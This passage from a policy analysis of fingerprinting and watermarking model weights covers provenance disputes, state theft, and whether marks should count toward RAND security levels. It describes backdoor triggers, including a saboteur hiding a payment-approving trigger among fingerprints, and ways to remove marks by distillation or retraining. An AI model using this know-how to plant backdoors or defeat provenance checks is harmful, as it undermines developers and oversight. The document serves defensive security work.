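Moonshot said Cursor's use of Kimi was authorised through a partnership with Fireworks AI, the hosting company, so this was not theft. The open question was whether Cursor had to credit Kimi. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* points out that Kimi's licence requires attribution from products above certain thresholds, including 100 million monthly users, though a separate commercial agreement could have changed those terms. Cursor later published a paper on how it had trained Composer 2 from Kimi's weights, and it used the same recipe for Composer 2.5 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).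 The affair doesn't seem to have hurt Cursor's products much.

The link would have been harder to show without the careless label, because Cursor offered only a service and nobody outside could compare the weights. Cursor's further training also used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had used on the model. In Llemma, the best-tested case for intrinsic fingerprints, the extra training came to only 37.5 per cent of the original.

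Outsiders can sometimes recognise a base model from its answers alone. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly samples single tokens from a service and compares how often each one appears. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer marketed as its own model, was 0.141 away from Alibaba's Qwen3 on the test's scale, almost the same as the median distance between two samples of the same model (0.140). The paper makes no claim about intent, and there may be an innocent explanation. Heavy retraining can also cause the test to identify the wrong base model. It placed a model that Nvidia had openly built on Llama closer to Qwen than to any Llama model.

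### What the three cases have in common

| | Llama3-V | Pangu Pro MoE | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could test | The weights | The weights | A service |
| Attempt to hide the origin | Renamed variables, perhaps added noise, deleted a complaint | Unproven | Left the base model out of the announcement |
| Main evidence | A natural feature: a rare skill and shared mistakes | A natural feature: a pattern in the weights | A model name in the service's responses |
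| Consequence | Apology and withdrawal | Denial, and no known penalty | Admission, and credit in later documents |

None of the evidence in these cases came from a planted mark. Mistral described its leaked file as watermarked but never said that the watermark had identified the customer. The cases therefore only partly support the commercial view of fingerprints. Signs of shared origin do put pressure on companies, but planted marks have not yet proved useful in a public dispute. They may have proved useful in private, since a company that receives a convincing match from a rival's lawyers has good reason to settle quietly.

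In the disputes that ended quickly, the accused party had a public product and a reputation to protect, and the copying was poorly disguised. Huawei also had a public product and a reputation to protect, but it denied the claim, and nobody could make it produce its training records. A court or other body that can order a remedy seems to matter most when the accused doesn't give in. This is more a reasonable guess than a finding, because none of the three disputes is known to have reached such a body.

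Such a forum would have to guard against faulty tests as well as bad faith. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* tried one method based on similar answers on two Pythia models, which researchers had trained separately on much the same data. The method wrongly put the probability that they were independent at about 1 in 100,000. *SELF* (2025) shows that an accuser can choose the inputs to some tests so that two unrelated models look alike, without changing either model. A judge should therefore let a neutral expert pick the inputs. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool could make, so they have it return "suggestive, not conclusive" when the evidence is middling. The tool made no false accusations in 107 comparisons between a model and one it was not derived from.

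### What a state lacks

| Condition | Intelligence service | Contractor working only for the state | Company with foreign customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product that outsiders can test | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Reputation or assets at risk abroad | Few | Few | Many |
| Little laundering | Unlikely | Depends on its skill | Depends on its skill and any help from the state |
| A forum that can order a remedy | Rarely, since courts often grant states immunity | Only where it has property or staff | Courts in the countries where it trades |

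An intelligence service that keeps a stolen model on its own network meets none of these conditions. It already expects foreigners to accuse it of spying, so another accusation would do it little harm. It is also far better equipped to remove a mark than the three developers who renamed some variables. An accusation would do more harm to a contractor with other clients or with staff who want to travel.

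The theft of a closed model would also differ from these disputes because the accused would have no licence to cite in defence, which would help the owner. But outsiders could not check the match by downloading both models, as they could in these disputes.

### If a state gives the weights to a company

A state might pass stolen weights to commercial firms. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China was aimed at a similar practice, in which a state hacks foreign companies to help its own. A firm that built the weights into a product for export would have customers, assets and a brand abroad. Foreign courts could order it to stop selling the product there, and governments could impose sanctions without proving who carried out the theft. Marks in the weights would then be useful again, for much the same reasons as in an ordinary commercial dispute.

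A fingerprint's usefulness depends on what the firm stands to lose. Suppose the stolen weights would add $50 million to its profits and a proven match would cost it $250 million in foreign business. The firm should refuse the weights if it thinks the chance of a proven match is above 20 per cent. In the earlier invented example of a thief selling access, the model surfaced 90 per cent of the time and the developer recognised it in 30 per cent of those cases. That gives a 27 per cent chance, so the firm would refuse. If the state instead supplied a model distilled from the stolen one, and the chance fell to 5 per cent, the expected loss would be $12.5 million and the firm would accept.

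The firm may have no choice about using the stolen weights, and it may not know where they came from. A government can order a company to use them, promise to cover its losses, or protect it from domestic courts. The Pangu dispute suggests that a large company with a strategic role can deny a claim and carry on, even when anyone can examine its weights. The firm could also offer the stolen model only to customers at home and sell its own model abroad. Even if the developer recognised the stolen model, it would have to take the evidence to a court in the country that stole it.

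## Whether marking should count toward security levels

A state that steals a model can usually avoid a penalty, so a developer's main protection is to prevent the theft. RAND's five security levels describe how well a developer can do this. If marking counted toward a level, a developer could earn a higher rating by planting marks, and a customer or regulator who relied on the rating would think the weights were harder to steal than they were.

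### What it means to reach a level

Each security level describes which attackers a system can stop. A system at SL1 to SL4 can probably stop attackers of the matching capacity. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, saying the owner could plausibly claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could achieve SL5 yet.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers |
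|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights on servers only, tracking of copies, outside testing | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct access to read the weights, decoys | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
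| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network or specialised tamper-proof devices | 8 |

An independent layer is a defence that should keep the weights safe even if every other layer has failed.

RAND worked with experts to list the minimum measures for each level, and each list includes everything in the levels below. The lists are a guide, so a developer may get the same protection in a slightly different way. RAND does not run a certification scheme, so whoever adopts the levels, such as a regulator or a large customer, would decide whether marking counts.

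### Marks in current standards

None of RAND's five lists includes a watermark or a fingerprint, probably in part because of the report's scope. RAND considers it important to plan for limiting the harm after a theft, but its report doesn't cover that.

The measures closest to marking are decoys and logs. At SL3, a developer might put a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, so that anyone who opens the file sets off an alarm. RAND calls decoys controversial and reports that many experts think they don't work, but SL4 includes high-quality, closely monitored ones. Logs begin at SL1 with a record of which account opened the weights and when. At SL4, the hardware prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs.

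These measures help investigators who start from the developer's own network more than those who start with a suspicious model on a foreign server. A developer could combine the two approaches by using marked weights from an old model as the decoy. If those weights later appeared elsewhere, the developer would know that an intruder had reached the server holding the decoy, even if the alarm had failed.

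A task force is turning SL5 into a detailed standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force wants American laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The main measures in its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), include a network with no outside connections, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and two-person control of critical operations. The absence of marking from these measures is only weak evidence that the task force would reject it, because the draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, whereas a developer can mark a finished model quickly.

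Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a government programme to make SL5 possible. The programme includes quarterly test attacks led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, and a dedicated counterintelligence effort, but no marking of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their levels for research know-how on top of the levels for weights. Their key findings mostly concern dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it, and don't mention marking either. Marking weights would do little to protect know-how anyway, since an employee can pass on an idea in a short conversation.

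Company policies have been less specific than any of these documents. RAND observed in 2024 that voluntary policies like those of Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Nevo later examined version 2 of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks and found that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their policies since, but a promise to reach a RAND level does not by itself commit a company to marking anything.

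### The case for counting marks

Marking is cheap compared with the rest of a security programme. Software can write a per-copy mark into a large model in minutes, and most of the cost would be paying staff to guard the keys and test suspicious models. SL4, by comparison, calls for a security team of about 100 people.

A mark can also reveal a theft that doesn't show up in the logs. RAND notes that most advanced attackers stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Suppose a developer's logs would reveal half of all thefts by states. If a stolen model surfaces 10 per cent of the time and its mark survives half the time, as in the first example of a state thief, the mark would reveal 5 per cent of the thefts missing from the logs, raising the share detected from 50 to 52.5 per cent. This small gain may justify a small cost, because a developer that doesn't know about a theft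 may lose its next model the same way.

A confirmed match would also help developers and governments respond to a theft. Developers at SL2 are already expected to report severe breaches, confirmed or suspected, to law enforcement, and officials would probably take a report more seriously if it included a match. Nevo wants key industry staff to get security clearances faster so that intelligence agencies can share classified warnings with them. Through these staff, a developer could also give an agency secret prompts to try on a suspicious model.

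The case for counting marks is strongest for insiders, and if marks belong in any level, they belong in SL3. To deter theft, SL3 includes telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights. RAND also suggests warning them that the company will prosecute tampering aggressively. Per-copy marks on exported files would make both warnings more credible. In the earlier invented examples, a mark raised the chance of punishment far more for a public leaker than for a state.

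### The case against

A security level measures how well a developer prevents theft, and a mark has no effect until the weights have been stolen. A mark therefore can't be one of the independent layers, because it wouldn't stop the theft if every other defence failed. Decoys and logs don't physically stop intruders either, but they can alert the developer while an intruder is still in the network. RAND's reason for using decoys is that they increase the chance that the developer responds before it suffers irreversible harm.

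Most marks would also probably fall short of RAND's standard of evidence. RAND left out some AI-specific defences, such as model pruning, because there was little evidence that they worked. The evidence for trigger fingerprints is worse, since deliberate attacks defeated most of them. Nobody has tested intrinsic fingerprints against a thief with a state's resources.

A more serious worry is that developers would use credit for marks to avoid stronger measures. At the higher levels, RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that slow down ordinary work. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. At SL4, for example, the hardware might allow no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size to leave in a year. Nevo points out that a company that invests heavily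 in security when its competitors don't can fall behind them, which gives it a reason to prefer a cheap mark to an inconvenient limit.

If a state makes ten independent attempts to steal a model, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent. Suppose the developer drops its limit on outgoing data because marking the weights gives it enough credit toward its security level. If each attempt's chance of success rises to 10 per cent as a result, the chance of a theft becomes 65 per cent. On the earlier estimates, the mark would reveal about one in twenty of those thefts, and only after the state had the weights. RAND warns against such trade-offs even between measures that do prevent theft, because extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

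The last objection is that an auditor can't check secret marks without learning the secrets. But auditors already handle sensitive information, and at RAND's SL3 outside testers can see the design and code of the security system. A leak about marks is harder to repair, but the auditor doesn't need to see every secret. The auditor could pick 250 prompts at random from a list of 24,576 and try them on the model. If all 250 worked, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that at least 98.8 per cent of the list worked. The developer would then retire those 250 prompts, about 1 per cent of the list.

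### A backdoor planted on purpose

A trigger fingerprint works the same way as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a secret input. Thiergart and colleagues warn that backdoors could be used to sabotage research or help someone steal the weights. Their draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it for attempts to plant backdoors. Nevo wants developers to design every interface to the weights so that no one can change them alone.

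A developer can plant its own fingerprints without breaking the rule about outside data, but they make it harder to show that the model has no backdoors. If a reviewer found a strange prompt that produced a strange answer, only the developer's secret list of fingerprints could show whether the developer or a saboteur had planted it. The developer could let reviewers submit the prompt to a locked machine that reports only whether the prompt is on the list.

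A saboteur might then try to add a backdoor to the list. An employee who helps to plant 24,576 fingerprints could include one that makes the model approve a payment when its input contains a certain phrase. A reviewer who inspected 250 entries at random would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Software would need to check every entry for answers that could cause harm. Two people should also approve the final list, as the SL5 draft recommends for sensitive operations on a developer's most important models.

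Better tools for finding backdoors would also help thieves, because a tool that can find a saboteur's trigger can probably find a fingerprint too. If a standard required both reliable backdoor detection and long-lasting trigger fingerprints, the two requirements would work against each other.

Marking each copy by reordering the model's units doesn't change its behaviour, but it complicates checks for tampering. RAND recommends comparing security software with a trusted master copy to detect tampering, and suggests that developers can extend the method to other parts of the system. If a developer used it for weights, every marked copy would differ from the master, so the developer would have to record a separate checksum (a short code computed from the file) for each copy. Intrinsic fingerprints avoid these conflicts because the developer doesn't change the model.

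Trigger fingerprints have little measured effect on ordinary performance. Even with 24,576 of them, Nasery and colleagues found no significant drop in benchmark scores, but small losses can go undetected. If a model answers 70 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a one-point drop could easily go unnoticed. The clearer drawback, which Russinovich and colleagues found, is that making fingerprints more robust can make a model follow instructions less reliably.

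### What an auditor could test

An auditor could test whether marks survive removal attempts by asking the developer to plant new ones in a spare copy of the model. A hired team that knew the marking method but not its secrets would try to remove them, and the auditor would then run the developer's test on the altered copy. Removal should count as a success only if the model keeps most of its ability, for example 95 per cent of its original benchmark score.

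The auditor would have to decide whether the team imitates a thief who publishes the model or one who only sells access to it, because that determines which tests the developer can run. The rules should also specify whether the team may train a new model on the marked model's answers. If so, most marks would fail after about $160,000 of computing, according to the earlier estimate.

RAND's attacker classes suggest a budget for the removal team of up to $1 million at SL3 and $10 million at SL4. At SL5 it would be $1 billion, which no auditor will spend. The team would also need access to the weights, which the developer could not let it take away. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming on the machines that hold a developer's most important models, and require all code to be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. Trial and error would be very slow under those rules.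 The auditor would probably have to use a smaller model and accept weaker evidence.

The auditor should also look for false alarms by running the test on unrelated models. If none of 300 matched, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent. The theoretical rates are far lower, but they depend on assumptions that this check does not need.

To assess custody of the keys, the auditor would check who can read them and whether the developer stores them away from the weights. RAND's SL3 testers get employee credentials, so they could try to steal the keys as well. The SL5 draft suggests enforcing two-person control with "split knowledge", which uses cryptography to divide a secret among several people. This is safer than dividing the list of fingerprints among the same people, because in a well-designed scheme one person's share reveals nothing about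 the secret.

A drill could measure how long a developer takes to check a suspected copy. The auditor might set up ten anonymous online services, run altered copies of a marked practice model on three of them, and ask the developer to identify the three. A developer that guessed at random would be right one time in 120. With secret prompts, the developer might have an answer within hours. Comparing weight files would take longer at SL5, because the suspicious file would count as outside data and the developer would have to screen it before bringing it near the original.

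### Three designs

| | Credit within a level | Separate requirement | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | A removal team with the matching attacker's budget must fail | The auditor reports how much effort removal took | No test |
| Custody of keys | The keys need the same protection as the weights | The keys are separate from the weights, and access takes two people | The auditor checks only that reviewers can identify planted triggers |
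| Time to an answer | The developer must meet a fixed limit, such as three days | The auditor measures the time in a drill | No test |

Counting marks toward a security level would do the most damage if developers could use them in place of other measures. Requiring marks in addition to those measures would avoid that, but many developers would fail, because stopping trigger fingerprints from working costs far less than an SL3 removal team could spend. A developer with excellent access controls could miss SL3 because of a weak mark, even though its weights were just as hard to steal. The level would be a less accurate guide to whether thieves can get in. Marks might still deter some thieves from trying, but an auditor has no way to measure that.

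If marks didn't count toward security levels, the levels would stay simple and developers would be free to experiment. RAND advises organisations with modest security budgets to rely on established products rather than build their own, and marking schemes are still mostly research projects. But developers may then neglect the problem. Nevo argues that companies bear only part of the harm when someone compromises their models, so they invest too little in security. They have even less reason to look for a theft that would embarrass them.

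The evidence best supports a separate requirement for detection and response after a theft. Whether a developer met it would not change the developer's security level, so a mark could not excuse a missing access control. The requirement should be that developers can recognise a stolen model, by whatever method they choose, because thieves could all concentrate on defeating a single compulsory scheme. Developers could start with intrinsic fingerprints, which mainly require keeping old weights and checkpoints, and add per-copy marks to files they export or send to partners. The requirement would be at least as useful at SL2 as at SL4, since a poorly protected developer is more likely to have its model stolen.

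Publishing that a team had spent $1 million and failed to remove a developer's marks might discourage a criminal group. But if a team succeeded with $50,000, publishing that would reassure such a group, so the auditor should give those details only to the developer and the government. Thieves could still guess which developers had weak marks if only those whose marks survived published their results.
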